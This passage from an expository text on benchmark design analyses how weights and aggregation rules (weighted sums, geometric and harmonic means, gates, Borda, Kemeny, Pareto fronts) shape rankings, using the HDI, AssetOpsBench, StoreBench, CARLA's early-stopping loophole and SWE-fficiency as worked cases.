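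Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the composite's variance and the others for 11% each, whether measured by correlation ratio or variance share. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the others, which must be a slip, because the shares of uncorrelated components add up to one.) If the dean standardises all three, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the correlation ratios are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others, and the variance shares are 23%, 39% and 39%. Standardising equalises the variances, but publications count for less than the other two because teaching and administration are correlated.

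Paruolo and colleagues then examined real indices. The Human Development Index (HDI) ranks countries, and the Times Higher Education Supplement (THES) ranking covers universities:

| Index | Component | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| | GDP per capita | 33% | 0.84 |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| | School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 |
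| THES 2008 | Academics' opinions | 40% | 0.81 |
| | Recruiters' opinions | 10% | 0.54 |
| | Teacher-student ratio | 20% | 0.21 |
| | Citations per academic | 20% | 0.38 |
| | International students | 5% | 0.16 |
| | International staff | 5% | 0.12 |

In the HDI, school enrolment has a third of the nominal weight of GDP but almost the same correlation ratio. In the THES ranking, the teacher-student ratio has twice the nominal weight of recruiters' opinions but less than half the correlation ratio. To summarise such mismatches, Paruolo and colleagues compare each component with the most heavily weighted one, first by nominal weight and then by correlation ratio, and report the largest difference between the two comparisons. This difference is 0.63 for the 2009 HDI, 0.42 for THES and 0.36 for the Shanghai ranking of universities. For the 2010 HDI, which has three equally weighted parts, it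 is only 0.07.

They describe the weights in cases like the 2009 HDI as "little more than cosmetic". This is right in that the four indicators rank countries in much the same way, so changing the weights would move few countries far. But it doesn't mean that enrolment contributes as much to the score as GDP. The average correlation between the four indicators is 0.74. If every pair had that correlation and all four had the same spread, the variance shares would be about 34% each for life expectancy and GDP, 22% for literacy and 10% for enrolment, almost the same as the nominal weights. Enrolment has a high correlation ratio mainly because countries with high enrolment also tend to be rich and healthy. A component with a weight of zero can have a high correlation ratio for the same reason.

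The variance share is therefore better for identifying which term in the formula separates the systems, and the correlation ratio is better for measuring how well a single component predicts the result.

### Why new weights may not help

A designer who finds a mismatch will want to adjust the weights until each component has its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues worked out when this is possible, measuring importance by squared correlation. For any set of target importances, exactly one set of weights meets them and adds up to 1, but some of those weights may be negative.

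Suppose two components have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, and the designer wants the second to be a third as important as the first, measured by squared correlation with the composite. If the second has a weight of zero, the composite consists of the first alone, so the second still has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The squared correlations are then 1 for the first and 0.64 for the second, which makes the second nearly twice as important as intended. Hitting the target takes weights of 1.71 and −0.71, so doing better on the second component would lower a system's score.

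Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five indices. Four of them needed negative weights: the 2009 HDI, both university rankings and an index of African governance. The fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, had a severe mismatch that could be repaired. Two of its parts had equal nominal weights of 2/7 but correlation ratios of 0.64 and 0.06. Changing those weights to 0.16 and 0.41, and adjusting the other three, would have met the stated targets.

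When no acceptable weights exist, Paruolo and colleagues suggest that developers either publish each component's measured importance instead of presenting the weights as importance, or change the aggregation rule. For a benchmark, it is often simpler to remove one of two overlapping tests.

### The AssetOpsBench competition

In late 2025, the data science conference CODS held a competition for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding out which faults a chiller's sensors can detect. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, later examined how the scoring had worked. Of 149 registered teams, 11 received a final rank. On the planning track, teams improved the instructions that produce a plan, and on the execution track they improved the code that carries it out. Everyone used the same language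 model. The scoring had two stages:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution

The public score came from 11 scenarios during the competition and the hidden score from 11 new ones afterwards. T-match is a semantic matching score. These are some of the final results:

| Place | Team | Planning | Execution | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
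| 1 | Smart Maintenance Crew | 56.528 | 57.318 | 57.002 |
| 2 | WaterLevel | 60.049 | 54.593 | 56.775 |
| 3 | LostSouls | 51.857 | 51.869 | 51.864 |
| 4 | BlueCube | 60.049 | 46.406 | 51.863 |
| 9 | horizon | 32.768 | 57.323 | 47.501 |

T-match had a nominal weight of 10% but added at most 0.05 points per track to any team's score, because it ran from 0 to 1 while the public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100. For example, WaterLevel's planning entry scored 72.73 on the public scenarios and 54.55 on the hidden ones, which together contributed 0.6 × 72.73 + 0.3 × 54.55 = 60.003 points. Its published planning score is 60.049, so t-match added 0.046 points. On a scale of 0 to 100, it would have added 4.6.

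Smart Maintenance Crew won the competition by 0.227 points, but Patel and colleagues found that WaterLevel would have won by 0.126 if t-match had been on the same scale as the other terms, as the weights imply. Third and fourth place, which were 0.001 apart, would also have swapped. Deleting t-match leaves Smart Maintenance Crew ahead by 0.230, so the competition was in effect scored without it.

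The split between the tracks was nearly as delicate. The crossing weight is the weight at which two systems tie and beyond which their order reverses. Let a be the weight on execution and 1 − a the weight on planning. WaterLevel leads by 60.049 − 56.528 = 3.521 points on planning, and Smart Maintenance Crew leads by 57.318 − 54.593 = 2.725 points on execution. They tie when

3.521 × (1 − a) = 2.725 × a

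a = 3.521 / (3.521 + 2.725) ≈ 0.564

The official weight on execution was 0.6. With equal weights, WaterLevel would have won by 0.398 points. According to Patel and colleagues, the organisers gave execution more weight because they considered it harder and closer to real use. That is a good reason for a weight above 0.5, but it is not enough to choose between 0.55 and 0.6.

Although execution had the higher nominal weight, planning accounts for 56% of the variance in the final scores of the 11 teams. That share falls to 37% without the two teams that scored about 32.77 on planning. An effective weight depends on which systems are scored, and in a small field one or two bad results can change it a lot.

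A shared first place would have been fairer. One more success on a hidden execution scenario was worth 100/11 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.64 points, about seven times the winning margin. The formula also gave public scenarios twice the weight of hidden ones, although public and hidden execution scores had a rank correlation of only −0.13. Thirteen entries are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but they don't support relying so heavily on the public scores.

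### Testing a set of weights

The first test is to leave out one component at a time, rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, and rank the systems again. If the ranking stays the same, the component is either redundant or, like t-match, inert. If the ranking changes a lot, its validity depends on whether that component belongs in the score. In the Benchmark Health Index, leaving out the component for room to improve moved benchmarks by 16 places on average, and one by 82. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the components carry different information. It also means that someone with a different view of what makes a benchmark healthy could get a very different ranking.

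Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The 11 teams in AssetOpsBench form 55 pairs. Ranking them by execution alone changes the order of 13 pairs, so tau is (42 − 13)/55 = 0.53.

| Weights | Winner | Tau with the official ranking |
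|---|---|---|
| Equal | WaterLevel | 0.89 |
| Execution only | horizon | 0.53 |
| Planning only | WaterLevel and BlueCube tie | 0.62 |

Equal weights change the winner, but tau is still high at 0.89 because a swap at the top lowers it no more than a swap anywhere else. The winner therefore needs a separate check. When the score uses execution alone, horizon rises from ninth place to first, but it leads by only 0.005 points.

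The next test replaces the official weights with many random sets drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. To draw a set, the auditor takes one random number from a gamma distribution for each component and divides each number by their sum. If every gamma distribution has a shape parameter of 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely. Shape parameters proportional to the official weights center the draws on those weights, and larger parameters keep the draws closer. Ten thousand draws are usually enough. For each draw, the auditor ranks the systems, calculates tau and records the winner.

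With only two components, the win rate under random weights can be calculated from the crossing weight, without simulation. Smart Maintenance Crew, the official winner, leads whenever execution has a weight above 0.564, so it wins in 44% of draws if all weights are equally likely. If the weights instead follow a beta distribution with shape parameters of 8 for planning and 12 for execution, the execution weight averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and Smart Maintenance Crew wins in about 64% of draws.

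These percentages depend on which weights the test allows. Patel and colleagues tried 80 settings, varying the execution weight from 0 to 1 and also the scale of t-match. The official winner came first in 44% of them, and tau averaged 0.61. But some of those settings give one of the two tracks no weight, which few organisers would defend, so 44% is not the probability that the right team won. Uniform draws have a related problem when there are many components. With ten, a given component gets more than half the weight in only about 0.2% of draws, so the test is a poor check on a formula that puts 70% on one component. The best approach is to ask several people which weights they would accept, then sample from that range.

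### StoreBench: a ranking that holds

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven language models run a simulated online clothing shop for 30 to 45 days at a time. Its composite score weights business at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. Business is the growth in the shop's net assets, on a scale set by simple scripted shopkeepers. Reliability combines on-time shipping with the handling of returns, and continuity is the share of working periods that the agent attended. Every model scored 1.000 for continuity.

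| | Business | Reliability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 |

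Raghuvanshi and colleagues recalculated the ranking with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and again using only the business component. The top four models and the last one kept their places. Only Gemini and GPT swapped places, under the weights that favour reliability.

The component scores show that other weights would not have changed the ranking much either. Each of the top four models beats the next on both business and reliability and ties with it on continuity, so no set of positive weights can reverse their order. Of the 21 pairs of models, only Gemini and GPT can change order. With the weight of continuity kept at 0.1, they tie when the weight of reliability is 0.31. When weights are drawn at random, with all combinations equally likely, GPT is ahead of Gemini in 66% of draws and DeepSeek leads the models in all of them. Tau never falls below 0.90, about the same as for AssetOpsBench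 under equal weights, but here first place never changes.

This stability applies only to changes in the weights. In a separate test, the models ran the shop for a simulated year using different agent software. Qwen moved from fourth place to second, and Muse Spark's score rose from 0.387 to 0.862.

Across the seven models, business accounts for 87% of the variance, reliability for 13% and continuity for none, but continuity does matter for weaker agents. When Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, in the simulated shop, its composite score on unseen tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373. Business contributed about 68% of that gain, reliability 23% and continuity 9%, close to the nominal weights.

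The ranking of the human experts against the models is less secure than the ranking of the models themselves. The experts were more reliable than DeepSeek but earned slightly less, so DeepSeek leads on business alone. With continuity again weighted at 0.1, the experts lead only if reliability has a weight above about 0.13. The human average also includes three results that replaced earlier completed attempts, two after coaching and one after a technical fault. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average from 0.708 to 0.656, which is below the scores of both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8 under the official weights.

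## Adding, multiplying or requiring a minimum

A weighted sum always lets a gain on one component make up for a loss on another, and changing the weights only changes how large the gain must be. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, give the example of a sustainability index in which economic growth can always make up for environmental destruction. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to change the aggregation rule.

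### From the average to the minimum

Suppose two systems take two equally weighted tests, each marked out of 100. One scores 90 and 30, and the other scores 58 on both.

| Rule | Formula | (90, 30) | (58, 58) | Worth of a point on the weaker test, in points on the stronger, at (90, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x + y) / 2 | 60 | 58 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | √(xy) | 52 | 58 | 3 |
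| Harmonic mean | 2xy / (x + y) | 45 | 58 | 9 |
| Minimum | the smaller of x and y | 30 | 58 | No number is enough |

Only the arithmetic mean ranks the uneven system first. The rules differ in how far a strong result can compensate for a weak one. If the system's weaker score stays at 30, it needs 86 on the other test to reach 58 overall under the arithmetic mean. It would need 112 under the geometric mean and 870 under the harmonic mean, both of which are off the scale. Under the minimum, no score on the other test would be enough, because the overall score can't exceed 30.

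The last column of the table gives the substitution rate, Munda and Nardo's term for the slope of the composite along one component divided by its slope along the other. In a weighted sum, this rate is the same everywhere. For the harmonic mean, the slopes are 2y²/(x + y)² for x and 2x²/(x + y)² for y, or 0.125 and 1.125 at (90, 30). A point on the weaker test therefore raises the composite nine times as much as a point on the stronger one, even though the nominal weights are equal.

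So a rule that allows less compensation creates a new dominant component, namely whichever one has the lowest number. That may not be the one the designer cares about. Here are the two melanoma programs again, with the original weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for melanomas found and 0.2 for speed:

| Rule | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.68 | 0.57 |
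| Weighted harmonic mean | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic mean, but 0 for any program that finds under 60% of melanomas | 0 | 0.67 |

Switching to the geometric or harmonic mean to penalize program A for missing melanomas would instead increase A's lead. The lowest score is program B's 0.15 for speed, so these means mostly penalize B for being slow. Only the last rule, which singles out the component that matters, ranks B first.

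The rules are sensitive to different normalisation choices. In a weighted sum, the width of a component's scale affects the ranking and its zero point doesn't. The reverse is true of the geometric mean. Doubling every system's value on one component multiplies all the composites by the same factor, so the order stays the same. This also solves the earlier problem with ratios to a baseline, since ratios of 2 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 1 whichever system is the baseline. But moving the zero point can change the order. If the speed scale reaches zero at 40 seconds instead of 20, program B's geometric mean rises from 0.57 to 0.75 and A's only from 0.68 to 0.70, so B overtakes A. The harmonic mean is sensitive to both choices.

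Measurement noise also biases the minimum downward. If a system is equally good on ten components and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, its lowest result will on average be about 3 points too low. The bias grows with the number of components, so a system tested on more things looks weaker.

### Gates

A gate sets the whole score to zero, or cuts it sharply, when a system fails a condition, and better results elsewhere cannot compensate for the failure. Above the threshold, the rest of the formula still applies, so Program B could drop from finding 70% of melanomas to finding 60% and recover the lost 0.03 by saving three seconds per image. Developers who know the formula will tend to end up with systems just above the threshold, so it should be set at a level the designer would accept.

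A gate also turns small measurement errors into large differences in score. On a test set with 100 melanomas, a program that finds 65% of them in the long run would fail a 60% gate about one time in eight, and a program that finds 55% would pass nearly one time in five. With 1,000 melanomas, the better program would fail less than one time in a thousand. Gates therefore need more test data than averages do, particularly for rare events, which are often what people want to gate on.

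Designers can apply a gate to a whole system, to each test case, or to entry to a competition. In the driving competition described below, a team must reach a minimum score on qualifying tracks before it may enter the main event. Designers can also mix rules, as in the driving benchmark NAVSIM, which multiplies a weighted average by gates for collisions and for leaving the road.

### The CARLA driving score

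CARLA is a simulator in which researchers test self-driving software on fixed routes through virtual towns. Its public leaderboard ranks entries by a driving score, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines as route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The penalty starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a factor, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route gets 60 with one vehicle collision, 36 with two and 0.6 with ten.

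Multiplying seems a sensible way to stop progress from making up for crashes. But the two components are not independent, because a car that drives further has more chances to hit something. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the consequences for a car that commits infractions at a steady rate. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction of it that the car drives, and I the average factor by which infractions shrink the penalty in each kilometre. After Lx kilometres the penalty is I^(Lx), so the driving score is

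DS(x) ≈ 100 · x · I^(Lx)

Its derivative is

100 · I^(Lx) · (1 + x · L · ln I)

The part before the bracket is always positive. Since ln I is negative, the bracket starts at 1 and falls as x grows, and the score peaks where it reaches zero:

x = −1 / (L · ln I)

For their own driving model, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 km and I = 0.43. As ln 0.43 is about −0.844, the best fraction is 1/(10.295 × 0.844) = 0.115, or about 1.2 km. The formula gives these scores for different stopping points:

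| Distance driven | Route completion | Penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4.9% | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 km | 11.5% | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 2 km | 19.4% | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| 5 km | 48.6% | 0.015 | 0.7 |
| 10.295 km | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Going from the first kilometre to the second doubles route completion but multiplies the penalty by 0.43, so the score falls by 14%. Each later kilometre adds proportionally less progress but multiplies the penalty by the same factor. The best distance in kilometres is −1/ln I regardless of the route's length, so it is a smaller fraction of a longer route.

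On routes of this length, stopping early raises a car's score whenever I is below 0.907, and a car with a higher I should finish the route. If a car's only fault is hitting other vehicles, I reaches 0.907 at about two collisions per route.

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested the idea on CARLA's 20 long validation routes. Their model normally completed 68.5% of a route and scored 0.96. When they made it stop after about a kilometre, it completed 11.5% and scored 5.10. The average penalty improved from 0.04 to 0.43, though the car drove no better. Stopping early also raised the score of a version trained without any data from the test town, from 1.08 to 3.73. In the competition, they made the car stop at 1.5 km because L and I were only estimates, and they came second on one of the two tracks.

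The winner of that track completed only 18.1% of the routes on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, either on purpose or in effect. Low completion could also mean that cars got stuck, but the CARLA organisers later wrote that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish.

### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the penalty with I itself, calculated from the number of infractions per kilometre driven. The normalised score is then approximately

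100 · x · I

This is linear in x, so a car with a steady infraction rate always raises its score by driving further. To keep scores in a familiar range, they also increased the penalty for each infraction, for example by lowering the pedestrian factor from 0.5 to 0.1. On this scale, their model scores 4.94 when it tries to finish the route. The version that stops early scores only about 2, an estimate from multiplying its published averages.

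*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses the normalised score for the long validation routes, where its driving planner scores 28.6 and the rule-based program that generated its training data scores 61.55. It keeps the official score for two benchmarks with shorter routes, which is wise because a rate per kilometre becomes erratic over short distances. On a 150-metre route, one vehicle collision amounts to 6.7 per kilometre, so with the original factor of 0.6, a car that finished the route would get 3 under the normalised score instead of 60 under the official one.

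One of those benchmarks, Bench2Drive, also reports a success rate. This is a gate on each route, because only a perfect driving score counts as a success. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that PlanT 2.0 beats an earlier planner, Think2Drive, on driving score (92.4 to 91.85) but trails it on success rate (83.8% to 85.4%). Both gaps are smaller than the variation between PlanT's training runs, so neither ranking is reliable.

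CARLA chose a different repair. Since March 2025, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* has used the penalty

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c · number of infractions)

where the coefficient c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The driving score is still route completion times penalty. If infractions weighted by these coefficients occur at a steady rate of k per kilometre, the score is

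DS(x) = 100x / (1 + kLx)

The score's derivative, 100/(1 + kLx)², is always positive, so driving further always raises the score. CARLA therefore says that early stopping "will no longer be valid", and advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

The new penalty removes the extreme incentive to give up after a kilometre, but a team that can predict where its car will crash may still gain by stopping just before. A car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre, which corresponds to I = 0.43 under the old rules, would score 7.2 for half the route and 7.7 for all of it, so driving the second half adds only about 0.5 points. Infractions don't occur at a steady rate, so stopping early can also raise the score. A car that drives the first half without a fault has 50 points, and if it would hit two vehicles in the second half, finishing would lower its score to 100/2.4 = 41.7.

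### One task out of 498

The harmonic mean can produce a similar concentration without any change in behaviour. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) is a benchmark that asks AI coding agents to make real software run faster. It has 498 tasks, taken from changes that human experts made to popular code libraries. The speedup ratio for a task is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, so 1 means that the agent matched the expert. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, with any ratio below 0.001 raised to 0.001:

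score = 498 / Σ (1 / ratio)

Each task adds 1/ratio to the denominator, and a lower denominator gives a higher score. An agent that matches the expert on a task adds 1, and one that is twice as fast adds 0.5. However fast an agent is, it can never reduce the denominator by more than 1 per task compared with matching the expert. But a ratio of 0.01 adds 100, and a ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the last would score 498/1,497 = 0.33.

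*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) reports how much of the denominator came from the worst tasks in each of eight submissions. The single worst task accounted for 6.3% to 33.6%, the worst five for 31.4% to 73.1%, and the worst ten for 58.5% to 82.8%. The 33.6% figure was for the official leader, the submission based on Claude Opus 4.5, which had a ratio of 0.00134 on that task. If it had matched the expert there, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

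To see how much this affects the ranking, Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5. A disastrous result on a task then lowers an agent's score by at most one unit compared with matching the expert, which is about the most it can gain by beating the expert.

| Model behind the submission | Official score | Official rank | Rank with a floor of 0.5 | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
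| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 1 | 3 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 2 | 5 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 4 | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 5 | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 6 | 6 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 7 | 4 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 8 | 8 | 38 |

Six of the eight ranks change, and 8 of the 28 pairs swap order. Chen and colleagues argue that the ranking depends on how much a low score on one task is allowed to lower the overall score. They don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor.

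A good reply, which they accept themselves, is that punishing severe slowdowns is a legitimate choice. Nobody wants to merge a change that makes one function hundreds of times slower, even if it speeds up twenty others. The harmonic mean also has a natural meaning here, in terms of total running time. Suppose each of the 498 workloads takes one minute with the expert's code. With the Claude Opus 4.5 submission, they would take about 2,200 minutes in total, including about 750 for a single workload, which would matter to someone who had to wait for all of them.

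But a very low ratio doesn't always mean a slowdown. The benchmark treats a failed or incorrect change as no change. If the expert made a workload 750 times faster and the agent left it alone, the agent's ratio is 1/750, or 0.0013, although nothing has become slower. The harmonic mean therefore gives the most influence to tasks where the expert found an enormous speedup and the agent missed it. Measuring this is reasonable, but the argument about harmful changes doesn't justify it. Separating missed speedups from actual slowdowns, and scoring the slowdowns against the original code, would answer most of the criticism.

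A rival benchmark, GSO, requires a minimum instead. On each of its 102 tasks, a change succeeds only if it is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. No single task can move the score by more than a percentage point, but an agent that reaches 95% of the expert's speedup on a task gets no credit for it. The submission based on GPT-5 is seventh of eight on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency, and the two benchmarks rank 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions differently. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, that number fell to 6, so the rule explains part of the difference. Differences between the benchmarks' tasks probably explain much of the rest.

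### Combining rankings instead of scores

Using only the order of the systems on each component also stops one extreme value from deciding the result. Borda count gives a system one point for every rival it beats on each component, then adds up the points. If there are no ties, it produces the same ranking as the mean win rate. Kemeny's method selects the ranking that disagrees with the components on the fewest pairs of systems.

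Suppose three tests rank three systems A, B, C, and two other tests rank them B, C, A. Borda gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins, although A beats B on three of the five tests. Kemeny's method puts A first, because the order A, B, C disagrees with the tests on 4 pairwise comparisons and the order B, A, C disagrees on 5. Without C, A would win under Borda too, so here as well the presence of a losing system can change the winner.

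Kemeny's method always ranks first a system that beats each rival on a majority of components, if there is one. According to Pavão, it also has a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which systems next to each other in the final ranking keep their order when all the others leave. But finding the best ranking becomes very slow when there are many systems, and sometimes there isn't a single best one. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real case from HELM's results on the formal logic questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

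| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. This is a Condorcet cycle. The Borda count gives all three models 3 points, and Kemeny's method produces three equally good rankings, each with a different winner.

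Munda and Nardo argue that if weights are meant to express importance, they must be used in a majority-based rule of this kind instead of a sum. Each weight then acts as a number of votes, and the size of a lead no longer affects the result. The argument is sound for weights meant that way, but when the sizes of the differences are meaningful, it is usually better to ask for exchange rates between the metrics and keep the sum.

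### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that cycles are a symptom of a general problem. Suppose there are at least three systems and at least two components. No rule can turn every possible set of component rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet these three conditions:

- If every component ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
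- The order of A and B depends only on how the components rank those two.
- No single component always decides.

The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the order of the systems, so it doesn't prove that fair composite scores are impossible, although people sometimes cite it as proof. A plain average of scores on fixed scales uses more than the order, and it satisfies all three conditions when we state the second in terms of scores. But averaging assumes that a point on one scale is comparable with a point on another. Whoever sets the scales and weights has to defend that assumption, and the theorem has no bearing on whether they can.

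The theorem also assumes that a rule must handle every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues tested majority comparisons on small groups of models from HELM, using many combinations of measures. The comparisons produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With three measures of accuracy, the ranking was always consistent. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent in 80.84% of cases.

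Single-peakedness is one pattern that guarantees consistency. It means that we can arrange the models along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure's scores peak at one point and fall with distance from it. If the number of measures is odd, majority comparisons then meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Rankings can also be consistent without this pattern. On OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, Gordienko and colleagues found this or a similar guarantee for only 4 of 80 datasets, but 40 of the 80 had a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle. For the rest, they suggest reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. This gave a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19.

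Designers should therefore check for cycles in their own data before worrying about the theorem. The choice of rule still matters for another reason, because some rules are easier to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top, assuming that training on a test is enough to come first in it. The table shows the result for the median model:

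| | Arithmetic mean | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects and 22 models | 28% of subjects | 78% of subjects |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks and 4,507 models | 54% of tasks | 92% of tasks |

The likely reason is that a huge lead on a few tests can outweigh small deficits on all the others in an average, but not in a win rate. This gives the win rate an advantage for benchmarks with public test questions. But entrants can still manipulate a win rate by submitting a second, deliberately poor entry, so an organiser has to decide which kind of rigging is easier to police.

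### The Pareto front

A designer can also choose not to combine the components. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the systems that no other system dominates. The rest can be rejected without deciding which components matter more, but choosing between systems on the front requires that decision, because switching from one to another always means doing worse on some component. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that benchmarks usually aim for one complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem, when they could leave some pairs of systems unranked.

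The front's usefulness depends on the data. In StoreBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro dominates the other six models, so it is the only model on the front. In the AssetOpsBench competition, three of the 11 teams are on the front: Smart Maintenance Crew, WaterLevel and horizon. Horizon is there only because of its tiny lead on execution. Dominance doesn't depend on the size of a lead, so an auditor should treat differences within measurement error as ties.

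The front also grows quickly with the number of components. Among 20 systems whose results on different components are unrelated, it contains an average of 3.6 systems with two components and 19.7 with ten, so with ten it excludes almost none of them. Correlated components make the front smaller, but with a dozen benchmarks it will rarely be small enough to choose from.

Plotting the front can reveal options that would never rank first under a weighted sum. Suppose one system scores (90, 30), a second (30, 90) and a third (58, 58). All three are on the front. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two gets 60 or more, so the balanced third system can never win. It ranks first under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum.

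### Which rule fits

An arithmetic mean is appropriate when an extra point is worth about the same at every level, or when the components are repeated measurements of the same thing. Its result is also the easiest to break down into each component's contribution. A geometric mean suits quantities that have a true zero and are compared by ratio, such as running times and speedups. It is a poor choice for percentages that can reach zero, because a single zero makes the whole score zero.

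The harmonic mean is natural for rates because the average speed over several equal distances is the harmonic mean of the speeds. Some benchmarks also use it to combine accuracy on known and unknown classes, so that a model cannot score well while neglecting either. The harmonic mean needs a floor, and whoever sets it should publish how much of the score the worst few cases account for. The minimum suits the rare case where the weakest part limits the whole and every part has enough test data.

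A gate is better than any average for a requirement that exists independently of the score, such as a legal limit or a maximum response time. The CARLA case suggests also checking, before multiplying by a penalty, whether a system can avoid the penalty by doing less. If it can, the designer should either divide by the amount of work done or fix that amount in advance.

Rankings are a reasonable choice when nobody can justify how much gain in one component should make up for a loss in another. When there are only two or three components and the people using the results have different priorities, the Pareto front is more useful to them than a winner chosen with somebody else's weights.

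## Predicting how a score will be gamed

Under any aggregation rule, people who want a higher score will look for the easiest way to get one. In a weighted sum, this depends on each component's weight and the effort needed to raise that component.

### Where the effort goes

Suppose that raising component i by one unit takes c_i days of work. Each day spent on that component then adds w_i/c_i to the score. If each c_i stays constant, a team that cares only about the score will work only on the component with the largest w_i/c_i until it reaches its maximum, then move to the next largest.

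Take the team behind melanoma program B, with these invented costs:

| | Weight | Days to gain 0.01 | Score gained per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 5 | 0.0010 |
| Melanomas found | 0.3 | 2 | 0.0015 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0040 |

Developers put all their effort into speed, even though it has the smallest weight, because it raises the score most per day of work. In 40 days, they cut the program's time per image from 17 seconds to 1, which raises its score by 0.16. Spending the same 40 days on detection would raise the share of melanomas found from 0.70 to 0.90 but add only 0.06 to the score.

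In practice, each further gain usually takes more work than the last. A common model is quadratic, where raising component i by g_i takes ½ · c_i · g_i² days. The next small gain then takes c_i · g_i days per unit and adds w_i per unit to the score. The best plan makes w_i/(c_i · g_i) equal for all components, because otherwise the team could raise the score by moving time from one component to another. This makes the improvement g_i proportional to w_i/c_i, and the days spent proportional to w_i²/c_i. If the constants c_i have the same ratio as in the table, 10 to 4 to 1, speed gets 46% of the days, accuracy 29% and melanomas found 26%.

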